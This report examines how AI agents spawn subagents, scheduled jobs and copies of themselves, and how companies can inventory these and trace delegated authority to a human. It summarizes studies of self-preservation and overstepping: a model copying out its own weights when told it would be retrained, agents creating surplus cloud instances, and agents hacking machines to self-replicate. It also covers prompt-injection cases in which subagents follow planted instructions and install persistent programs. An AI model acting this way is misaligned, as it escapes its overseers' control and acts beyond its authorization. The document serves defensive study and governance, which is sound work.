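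Ines would therefore have to find every subagent that the main agent started between 9:00 and 9:30, and everything those subagents created later. The delay also affects legitimate changes. If she gave the main agent a stricter rule at 9:30, the subagent would keep following the old one, just as OpenClaw's subagents keep outdated copies of some tool restrictions.

Cai and colleagues tested a related fault by asking OpenClaw's main agent to read a file containing the word "SAFE" and record that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the word to "COMPROMISED". The main agent recorded the file as safe because it had no information about the change. None of the paper's demonstrations removed an instruction from a parent and then checked its children, so the claim that children keep an instruction removed from their parent depends on the model. The claim is still convincing for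 any framework that copies memory only once, at the start.

### Demonstrations in three frameworks

To test inheritance, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had the main agent start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When somebody sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", it read the file and reported its contents, although nobody had given the subagent that rule.

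In another test, the main agent started one subagent to report the price of Bitcoin and another to track it every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers told the first subagent to stop the other, and it did. In a third test, a subagent with an unrelated task followed instructions to run a disguised program and register it to start at every login, and the program ran by itself after a restart.

All these demonstrations used OpenClaw. Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which create only task-oriented subagents.

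| Weakness | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child receives all of its parent's memory | Yes, if session-based | No, only what the parent passes on | No, only what the parent passes on |
| Corrections don't reach a running child | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No limit on tools by role | Yes | Yes, but it asks the user to confirm some commands | Yes |
| A child can stop its sibling | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

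Cai and colleagues say Hermes and Agent Zero did better mostly because they lack certain features. Either framework could develop OpenClaw's weaknesses if it adds subagents with continuing sessions.

The researchers repeated the OpenClaw attacks with models from five more vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI), and the failures occurred with all five. They conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model provides no meaningful security. This is persuasive for inheritance, because the framework determines what a child agent receives. It is less persuasive for what the child agent then does, because the paper gives no success rates and some models running in OpenClaw resisted attacks much better than others in Yao and colleagues' tests.

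The setup was close to OpenClaw's defaults, except that the researchers turned on command-line access. But they gave the subagents many of the harmful instructions directly, so the demonstrations mainly show that OpenClaw had no barrier against these actions, not how easily a stranger could cause them.

### A registry and a revocation log

Cai and colleagues propose a registry of what each agent may do. When a parent agent creates a child agent, it registers the tools and permissions that the child's role needs, and it can't grant anything it doesn't have itself. The framework then checks every action the child takes against the child's registry entry. If a child tries to stop another child of the same parent, the framework holds the request until the parent approves it.

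Nobody can change an entry after the child starts, so an attacker can't widen the child's permissions, but an operator can't narrow them either without stopping the child. Roles may also be too coarse. A subagent that tells jokes doesn't need a shell, so the registry would have blocked the program that started at login. But Ines's subagent needed a shell to follow the log, and it could also use that shell to add a line to a crontab.

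For memory, the paper proposes that parents give children only the parts that suit their roles. It also proposes a shared log in which parents record every update and revocation, and nobody can delete an entry. Before acting on something in its memory, a child checks the log:

an item is valid if the log contains no revocation of it dated after the child started

In Ines's case, the log would show a revocation at 9:30. The subagent that started at 9:10 would see that the revocation came later and ignore the planted instruction. But the rule as written fails for the grandchild that started at 9:40, because the revocation came before it started and so the instruction counts as valid again. The rule should instead compare the revocation time with the time the instruction first entered any agent's memory, which would fix this.

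A model might also skip the check, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework runs the check itself before letting an action take effect. They argue from their model that these defenses would have stopped each attack, but they don't report testing a working version. The log also has no effect on anything a child has already set up outside the framework, because cron doesn't read it before running a job.

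### Copies on other machines

A subagent normally depends on the company that runs its model, so someone can stop it by revoking a key, as Rezvov did. That wouldn't work on an agent that had copied the model to another machine. Researchers call this kind of copying self-replication. A full copy has to include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the program that runs the model, and the agent's instructions.

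Early tests divided self-replication into parts. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, covered obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, running them elsewhere and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. But according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), RepliBench never combined the parts into one run.

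Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, instructed each agent they tested to break into a second machine with one deliberate weakness and install a working copy of a model there. No human helped after the first prompt. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
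| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

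Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The paper's main figures leave out refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B. But refusals offer limited protection, because they depended on how the researchers worded the request. Opus's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so the models available in December 2026 would probably do better.

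Copies could also make further copies. In the most ambitious test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. The three copies took one prompt and 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a more controlled test with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate without refusals fell to 9% for the second copy in the chain and 6% for the third. At 6%, each copy would need to make about 16 attempts, on average, before somebody removed it just to replace itself.

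This was the least realistic of the setups. The researchers told the agents to replicate and named the target. The target had no defenses beyond its login, its application held the credentials needed to take it over, and it had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs. The experiment left out finding such machines on the internet, which is probably the hardest step. The results are evidence of what a person could do by deliberately deploying these models, at least against a poorly protected machine.

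### Copies made to keep a service running

Agents can also make copies because a task seems to require them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that can run many instances of the same program. They told each agent that it was part of a service that had to stay available, and that it should take "appropriate measures" if the number of instances fell. An automated process kept reducing that number.

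Adding instances to the existing group worked only briefly, because the process removed them. The solution was to create a separate group that the process wouldn't affect. Of the 21 model variants, 18 started at least one new instance in some trials, but only seven created a separate group that kept the service running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%.

Many agents also created too many instances. Eleven of the variants sometimes started more than three, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of its trials. In one failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new group of three instances, saw that the old group was still shrinking, and created another group of three. Qwen3-32B issued a command to create a group of eight, then issued it again. These agents had trouble recognizing that they had already finished.

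Liu and colleagues describe this as self-replication under a threat of termination and write of "survival-driven behaviors". That goes further than the evidence, because the agents were told to keep the service available, and starting new instances is an obvious way to do that. The surplus instances are more relevant here, because nobody asked for them and somebody would have to pay for them. A company might well ask an agent to keep a service running, which makes this test more realistic than Palisade's, even though the agent was, oddly, part of the service it was protecting. The owner could easily find the extra instances because they were all on the owner's cluster. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be quicker to recognize that they have finished.

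### What agents do when nobody asks

Shapira and colleagues' agents mostly wrote text when left alone. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) covers three of them over 22 days and 335 sessions, in which they edited text files 707 times. According to the dashboard, the agents wrote some of the longest documents without prompting from a researcher, including a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. As noted earlier, the agents rarely scheduled jobs unasked.

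An edit to a text file can still have lasting effects, because OpenClaw loads some of these files into later sessions. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and tracked changes to the file that holds each agent's core instructions. The agent on MiniMax-M2.1 changed its file the most, while agents on weaker models hardly changed theirs. Agents whose original instructions put security first also made far fewer changes.

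The rewriting did no measurable harm in this test. Liu and colleagues gave one of MiniMax's rewritten files to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The injections succeeded less often on all four, with the largest drop from 53% to 33%. The agents may have picked up this caution from the forum, where security was a popular topic, so a different forum could have had the opposite effect.

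Air and colleagues cite a similar result for replication. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But models can attempt it in specific circumstances. In a 2024 study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

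By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion left repeating scripts behind although no person had told them to. So the finding that agents rarely schedule work unasked may not hold for agents that are trained to be persistent or given impossible tasks.

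## Surveys and scans: how much of what agents create is known

A company that wants to find what its agents have left behind has to search many places controlled by different people, which researchers running an experiment do not have to do.

### Where the records are

| What an agent created | Where its record is | Who can usually read it | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cron job | One user's crontab on one machine | That user and the machine's administrator | Every other user and machine |
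| Cloud task | The vendor's list for one person's account | The account holder | Colleagues' accounts and other vendors |
| Repository workflow, a file telling the code host to run commands on a schedule or after a change | The code repository | Anyone with access to the repository | Every other repository |
| Job inside an application | A table in the application's own database | The application's administrators | Every other application with a scheduler |
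| Webhook subscription | The service that sends the messages | Whoever manages the account there | Every other service that can send messages |

The record of a single automation can be split between two of these places. Ines's GitHub trigger works only if somebody installs Anthropic's GitHub app on the repository. A colleague checking the repository's settings would see the app, but the task it starts is in Ines's own account, which Anthropic doesn't share with her teammates. A task with only a GitHub or API trigger also has no next run time, so a search for upcoming runs would miss it.

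Even a complete entry may not show whether a job is working. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, even if the model couldn't do what the prompt asked. Archiving that session later changes the label to "Cancelled".

The traces on one machine can be scattered too. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that an agent's identity settings, saved knowledge, messages and actions each leave different evidence, which investigators have to analyze in different ways.

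A company could copy all these records into one list, but it would first need to know that each machine, account and application exists.

### Counting agents from outside

OpenClaw is one of the easier agents to count because some users leave its control page open to the internet. The figures below come from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), *ASTELD* (2026) and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

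| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2026 | 21,639 | Pages titled with either of the program's two earlier names | Censys |
| Early 2026 | 28,663 | Internet addresses with an exposed control page | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine |
| February 12, 2026 | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing copies | Constantinescu |
| Late March 2026 | About 500,000 | Internet-facing copies | *ASTELD* |
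| March 31, 2026 | 63,070 | Copies that answered a probe that day | Censys, in CyberDesserts |

The two counts from late March differ by a factor of about eight. Most exposed copies are unlikely to have disappeared within days, so the counts probably measure different things. Even within one article, Techzine uses two units. Its headline refers to over 40,000 agents but its text counts 28,663 addresses, presumably because one address can host several agents. Censys searched for the names Moltbot and Clawdbot in the week the program was renamed OpenClaw, so it would have missed any copies already showing the new name.

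All these scans also miss OpenClaw agents run in the normal way, because by default OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine. Many users who want remote access reportedly set up a private tunnel, and Censys knows of no authoritative count of these setups. The scans therefore count only the agents that people opened to the internet, not all the agents that exist or the jobs those agents have created.

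*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic index, documents the capabilities, autonomy, safety and other features of 30 widely used agent products. It counts each product once, however many copies are running.

### Asking organizations

The most detailed survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, a nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so several times. The most common location was internal automation or scripting environments (51%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

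Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) and helped write the questionnaire, although the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Respondents reported agents they had already found, although the headline is that enterprises "have" unknown agents. The survey's definition included any "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff hadn't known about, and a company that found one forgotten workflow counts the same as a company that found a thousand.

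The alliance contrasts the 82% with the 68% who reported high confidence in their visibility. Since the two figures add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must belong to both groups. Their confidence may be justified, because a team that has just searched for agents and found several has good reason to feel better informed. A low discovery rate wouldn't have been reassuring either, since a team that never searches has no discoveries to report.

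The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, for the identity company Strata. Only 21% of organizations kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and another 32% had records that weren't updated in real time. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were allowed to do. Okta also sells identity tools. Its result combines three kinds of knowledge, so it isn't clear how many executives lacked only one of them.

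Data from actual machines would be better evidence than executives' impressions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents access to a tool or service. The vendor also estimates that security teams see about a third of their organization's AI use. It based this estimate on customers of its own discovery product, who probably bought it because they already suspected that some AI use was going unseen.

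The sponsors have an interest in alarming results, but the results may still be true. A review of 107 academic studies, also cited by Canale and Soulis, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their employees use. Most organizations that search will probably find agents they hadn't listed. However, none of these surveys counts the jobs and triggers that agents have created.

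### Three ways to build an inventory

A company can require people and agents to register each new agent or job when they create it. The entry can record its creator, purpose and end date, which are hard to work out later. But registration covers only the routes that enforce it, and Ines's agent added its crontab line with an ordinary shell command. Registration may also depend on people being open about their use of AI. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used it. Unless somebody removes old entries, the registry will also list jobs that ended long ago.

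Scanning can find agents that nobody registered. Canale and Soulis built a scanner called Agent Detector that checks Windows computers every hour. To find home-made agents, it looks for programs that are connected to a known AI service and have also started a shell. It requires both because ordinary developer tools also connect to the internet and run commands.

The detection method was tested on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary workloads. It found every agent in most runs. It also did not flag any "behavioural twin", meaning the same program as an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler rules that didn't check which service a program used flagged all the twins.

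An agent that ran intermittently appeared in only about one scan in three. Repeated scans can keep missing a scheduled job because it runs at fixed times. If it runs for 20 seconds on the hour and the scanner runs at half past, the scanner may never find it running. If each scan instead had an independent one-in-three chance of finding the agent, eight hourly scans would all miss it only (2/3)⁸ of the time, or about 4%.

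Agent Detector would miss Ines's automations. Her scripts never call a model, so they resemble the twins that it correctly ignores. It also doesn't cover agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud, such as her hourly task. Even an excellent detector of agents can therefore miss almost everything that agents create, and the company would need to search crontabs and running programs separately.

Bills and network traffic can reveal automations that the other methods miss, as dev112's billing page did with the Codex scripts. But a bill usually identifies an account or key, which several agents may share. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run agents on shared keys.

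Network monitoring shows a connection to a service but not which program opened it. It also misses locally run models and many laptops outside the company network. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's tool for discovering cloud applications recognizes more than 31,000 of them but can't discover any that aren't in its catalog.

The table applies the three methods to what Ines's agent left behind.

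| | Registration | Scanning | Bills and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud task | In Anthropic's list for her account | Not on any company machine | Part of her Claude usage |
| Script on the company server | No entry | Visible, but looks like any other script | Regular messages to Slack |
| Crontab line | No entry | Visible if the scan reads crontabs | Nothing |
| Rented machine | In the cloud provider's list, without its purpose | Missed unless the scan includes rented machines | On the cloud bill |

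No method finds everything, and most of the clues don't explain why the automation exists. The company would have to combine them and then ask Ines.

Even if a company finds more of its automations, their number might not fall back to what it was before agents. Canale and Soulis use a model of creation and removal like the one described earlier, but apply it to a company's unapproved tools and automations and include the new ones that people's agents add every month. In their example, existing automations create new ones at a rate of 10% of the stock per month. If the company retires 15% a month, the stock levels off at ten per employee, ten times the level without agents. Canale and Soulis chose these values to illustrate the pattern, and they know of no measurement of how often automations create others.

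### Estimating what both lists miss

A company could estimate how many automations, schedules and agents its agents have created with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch have marks. The company's two catches would be a registry and a scan.

As an illustration, suppose a registry lists 120 jobs, a scan finds 90, and 60 appear in both. Two-thirds of the jobs in the scan are in the registry. If the registry also contains two-thirds of all jobs, then

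total jobs = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different jobs, so an estimated 30 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that being in the registry makes a job no more or less likely to appear in the scan. That assumption tends to fail for jobs that agents create. Jobs that an agent creates through an approved product are easy both to register and to find, but both methods may miss a script that it starts from the shell. If the company had another 200 scripts that neither method could find, the true total would be 380, but the three counts and the estimate of 180 would not change.

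Other errors push the estimate upward. A job may be listed as "checkout monitor" in the registry but only by a file name in the scan, so the company may miss the match. If it recognized just 40 of the 60 matches, it would estimate 270 jobs. Out-of-date entries also make the estimate too high. If 30 of the registered jobs had already ended, the scan couldn't have found them, and the correct calculation would be 90 × 90 ÷ 60 = 135.

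Adding a third list, such as cloud bills, helps only if it covers things the other two miss. A more reliable approach would be to choose some machines at random and have somebody search each one thoroughly. That would give the company an estimate for all its known machines without assuming that the lists are independent, but the estimate wouldn't cover cloud tasks or machines the company doesn't know about.

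### What the rules require

The record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the duties to these dates in 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, confirms the 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

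From then on, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organizations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Organizations that use the systems must also monitor them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

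These duties almost certainly don't apply to Ines's automations, because checking whether an online shop works isn't a high-risk use. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, AI used only for automation or convenience unrelated to safety isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Her two scripts probably aren't AI systems, because they follow fixed steps and the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs.

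A recruitment agent that created a nightly job to rank applicants would be a harder case. Article 12 requires the logs of high-risk systems to help identify any "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Creating the ranking job might be such a change. But the article doesn't mention jobs that a system creates, and a job running outside the original system might produce no logs.

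The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may already reach further. Canale and Soulis point out that an organization subject to it must know which outside processors receive personal data. That should include any company that receives customers' details from an agent's script, even if nobody at the organization knows the script exists.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) addresses the problem more directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated on May 20. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, which covers the January version, describes compliance as voluntary but notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's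 identity and permissions, so that the organization can remove identities it no longer needs. It also advises organizations to record when people delegate authority to agents, and acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create subagents.

If Ines's company followed this advice, it would have a record of her agent and perhaps of its subagents. It might have no record of the scripts or the crontab line, because they run under Ines's accounts and have no agent identity. IMDA also allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of a person or department. If the supervising agent has ended, that record alone won't identify a person.

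## Tracing a descendant's authority to a human

A list of agents and jobs can go out of date while the jobs keep running. Another approach is to give each job proof of who authorized it and have services require that proof every time the job acts. If Ines's script had to provide this proof before posting a message, the messaging service could trace the message to her even after every agent between her and the script had ended.

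Her scripts can't do this now, because each holds only a copy of a Slack key. Slack can verify that the key is genuine, but not who put it in a script or why. Many services instead use access tokens, which are strings that a program presents to show that somebody has authorized it to do certain things. Ordinary tokens usually permit less than keys and expire sooner, but anyone who copies one can use it.

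### A chain of signed grants

A chain of authority can use digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give a public key to anyone. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

Suppose the messaging service at Ines's company accepted signed grants instead of copied keys. Ines gives her main agent a signed grant containing the agent's public key, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time. The main agent signs a narrower grant for a subagent. The subagent sets up an hourly job, gives it its own key pair and signs a third grant for the job.

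| Signer | Recipient | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Main agent | Read the checkout's logs and status page, post to any engineering channel, create scheduled jobs, and pass permissions on through two more grants | Next Monday, 9:00 |
| Main agent | Subagent | Read the logs and status page, post to the alerts channel, create one scheduled job and pass permissions on to it | Friday, 18:00 |
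| Subagent | Hourly job | Read the status page and post to the alerts channel, but pass nothing on | Friday, 17:00 |

Each grant is narrower than the one before it. The rule that a grant may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it is called attenuation. In symbols, where ∩ means "only what appears in both":

job's authority = Ines's grant ∩ main agent's grant ∩ subagent's grant

The job's authority also ends at the earliest of the three expiry times. An agent that signs a grant for more authority than it received therefore gives its child nothing extra.

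To post a message, the job signs the request with its own private key and attaches all three grants. The table shows how the service would handle two requests. In the second, the job has followed an instruction that somebody planted on the status page.

| Check | Wednesday, 15:00: post an outage warning to the alerts channel | Wednesday, 16:00: post a link to the company-wide channel |
|---|---|---|
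| Did Ines sign the first grant, and may she post there herself? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the recipient of each grant sign the next one? | Yes | Yes |
| Does every grant stay within the one before? | Yes | Yes |
| Are all the grants still in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the job's key sign this request? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the last grant cover the request? | Yes | No |
| Result | The service posts the message | The service refuses |

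The job can't get around the refusal by adding the company-wide channel to its own grant, because the subagent's signature would no longer match. A new signature from the subagent wouldn't help either, because the main agent never gave the subagent access to that channel.

The service doesn't need to contact either agent, so the chain still works after both have ended. That makes it suitable for orphans, but the job can also keep posting even if Ines changes her mind on Tuesday. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, warns that delayed operations can outlast their approval. Ending a grant early requires a separate way to revoke it.

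Tracing authority to Ines also depends on protecting her private key. If she keeps it in an ordinary file on her laptop, an agent with access to her shell could read the file and sign any grant in her name. She needs to store the key where it can produce a signature only after she confirms.

### Nested actors in OAuth

Many online services already use OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application use part of somebody's account without learning the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, extended it to chains of programs in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020). A program sends the token it holds to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. The server can use the new token's "act" field to record which program is acting, with earlier actors nested inside. A token for Ines's hourly job would name Ines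 as its subject and the job as its current actor. The subagent would be nested inside the job's entry, and the main agent inside the subagent's.

These nested entries preserve the history, but the IETF calls earlier actors "informational only" and tells services to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor. A service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the job's token because an attacker has taken over the subagent, even if the takeover is known. It has to rely on the authorization server to have made the right checks before issuing the token.

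The history may also be missing. If a program submits Ines's token without a second token identifying the program, the server issues a token that impersonates her, and the service can't tell the program from Ines. The standard suggests restricting each token's scope and lifetime to limit abuse.

Two proposals from 2026 try to make these records more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate a chain over several exchanges, because the standard has no common rules for this. The six differ partly in how much of the chain a service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem: different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person.

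### One record that travels with the task

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), published in March through the New Zealand company Helixar, describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the whole delegation history in a single token. The token contains the person's identity, their instruction in ordinary language, the permitted tools, the maximum number of hops and an expiry time (24 hours by default). Each agent that receives the task adds an entry describing what it intends to do. The signature on each entry covers all earlier entries, so altering or removing an entry invalidates every signature from that point on.

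A program that receives the token checks the protocol version, the expiry time, the signature on the original grant, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the number of hops and the session. It needs only a public key, the session's identifier and the current time, so it can do this offline.

This works less well for scheduled jobs. Each run of Ines's cloud task starts a new session, but a token is valid only in the session it was issued for. The runs would fail the last check unless the framework treated them all as one session. Even if it did, the default expiry would stop the job after a day. Ines could issue a new token that refers to the old one, but she would have to do so daily or choose a longer expiry.

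In version 0.1, every signature uses the issuer's key. A signature therefore shows that somebody with that key recorded a step, but not which agent took it. If the agents themselves held the key, one compromised agent could forge the entire record, including the human's grant. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. The protocol records what the person authorized but does not enforce it, so another program would have to block any action that went beyond the instruction.

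Dalugoda says that checking a chain of ten hops takes less than two milliseconds. This is plausible, because checking eleven signatures at up to 0.1 milliseconds each would take at most 1.1 milliseconds, but the paper describes no test. Services and agents would also need to adopt the protocol. Of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

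### A live map of delegations

A token can't change after somebody has issued it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead keep delegations in a central database that services consult whenever an agent asks for something. The database stores relationships such as "Alice delegated to Planner until midnight" and "this folder belongs to the web project". An agent gets access only if two conditions hold:

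- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a human who may use the resource.
- The agent has an active session in the part of the organization that the resource belongs to.

Deleting a delegation takes effect at the next check, unless the agent has another valid chain.

In the paper's example, Alice delegates to an agent called Planner, which lets DocReader read design documents and lets Copilot change code. DocReader can open a document in Alice's project because both conditions hold. The document contains a malicious instruction to push the project's code to production. If DocReader tries to follow it, the system blocks the push because DocReader has no permission to change code. But DocReader could pass the instruction to Planner in its report, and Planner could pass it to Copilot. The system would then allow the push, because Copilot has permission to change code.

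Ibrahim and Li prove that every permission an agent receives traces back to a human who has the same permission. The system treats agents as a new kind of user that can't appear in the existing rules for people, so an agent can get access only through the added rule, which requires both conditions. The proof assumes that the database entries are true, and its guarantee covers a resource only if every request for that resource goes through the check.

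The proof guarantees that a human is at the start of the chain, but that human may not be the one whose task the agent is doing. If Ines and a colleague delegate to the same agent, it might use the colleague's permission to open a file for Ines that she couldn't open herself. The proof also doesn't show that each delegation is narrower than the last. Whoever writes the rules has to define what counts as narrower.

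Tests of this design on artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack measured its speed and memory use, but not its resistance to attacks. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relationships, half of the checks took less than 7 milliseconds. Adding agents raised the median check time by 30% and more than doubled the average, so some checks were much slower. Recording a new delegation and session typically took between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds.

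| | Signed grants, as in the worked example | OAuth token exchange | Human Delegation Provenance, version 0.1 | Relationship database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chain is | In the grants that the job presents | In the token, as a history | In one token that every agent extends | In a central database |
| Who vouches for each hop | The agent that delegates | The authorization server | Whoever holds the issuer's key | The components trusted to write to the database |
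| Must each hop be narrower? | Yes | No | No | Only if the organization writes such rules |
| What must be online | Nothing but the service itself | The authorization server, at each exchange | Nothing but the service itself | The database, at each check |
| Difficulty for an hourly job | Ines can't easily end it early | It needs a new token when the old one expires | A new session fails the check | It needs an active session for every run |

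For Ines's company, the database looks best for jobs that run for months, since she could end a job by deleting an entry. Signed grants are more useful when the job acts on another company's service, which can't check her company's database.

### Seven requirements, and how far current systems meet them

Each of these designs solves part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources, proposes seven requirements for a complete system, and rates three setups against them. The first connects an agent to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), with OAuth controlling access. The second is Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock Agents. In the third, an agent at one company delegates to an agent at another.

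| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action traces to a verified chain, not just a valid credential | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Each delegation states its permitted operations, resources, recipients, duration, depth and purpose | Substantial | Partial | None |
| No hop grants more than it received | None | None | None |
| The task limits what agents may learn by combining sources | None | None | None |
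| Authority ends with the task, and people can withdraw it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| An independent control can block each action before it happens | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Tamper-resistant records attribute each action to a human | Partial | Substantial | None |

The "substantial" ratings for tracing and records in Bedrock Agents are generous if the aim is to find a person. Bedrock links each call to the role that the agent runs under, but not to the human who asked for the work. The ratings for ending authority also need careful reading, because both products base expiry on time and cannot detect when a task is over.

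Surapani and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents passing each other credentials that don't include the task they are for. In Bedrock Agents, for example, a second agent starts with the permissions of the first agent's role, whatever the user asked for.

Some existing tools guarantee attenuation. Anyone who holds a macaroon, a token format from 2014, can add restrictions to it, such as a time limit or a named recipient, before passing it on. The companies involved still have to agree on what those restrictions mean. Limits on combining information are much less developed. An agent that may read a calendar, a contact list and a mailbox can work out things that none of them reveals alone, and no mechanism in the review fully addresses this.

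No deployment in the reviewed literature met all seven requirements across organizations. This is weaker evidence than a test of real systems, because the third setup was an illustration and the ratings were judgments by two of the authors. They initially disagreed on nine of the 70 in their main comparison. A company could also have a better system that it hasn't described publicly. But the conclusion is plausible, since every organization in a chain would have to preserve and understand the same records.

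Surapani and colleagues consider existing mechanisms good enough to handle tracing, expiry and record-keeping within one organization. They may not be enough for Ines's employer, because her single request about the checkout already involves Anthropic, GitHub, Slack and a cloud provider.

### Where the standards stand

Most standards work on agents is still at the proposal stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but a draft doesn't have the IETF's endorsement unless it goes through the approval process. The table draws on the drafts, an account by Surapani and colleagues that runs to August 16, 2026, and work by Otsuka and colleagues from April.

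| Organization | Work | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth token exchange | Published standard since 2020 |
| IETF | OAuth 2.1, which consolidates earlier security advice | Working-group draft in August; the group planned to submit it for approval in December |
| IETF | *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, known as AIMS | Individual draft, revised on July 6; no working group had adopted it by mid-August |
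| IETF | The two proposals for actor records | Individual drafts from April and June |
| IETF | Human Delegation Provenance | Individual draft in March |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Concept paper on agent identity | Five areas of focus, but no instructions for building anything |
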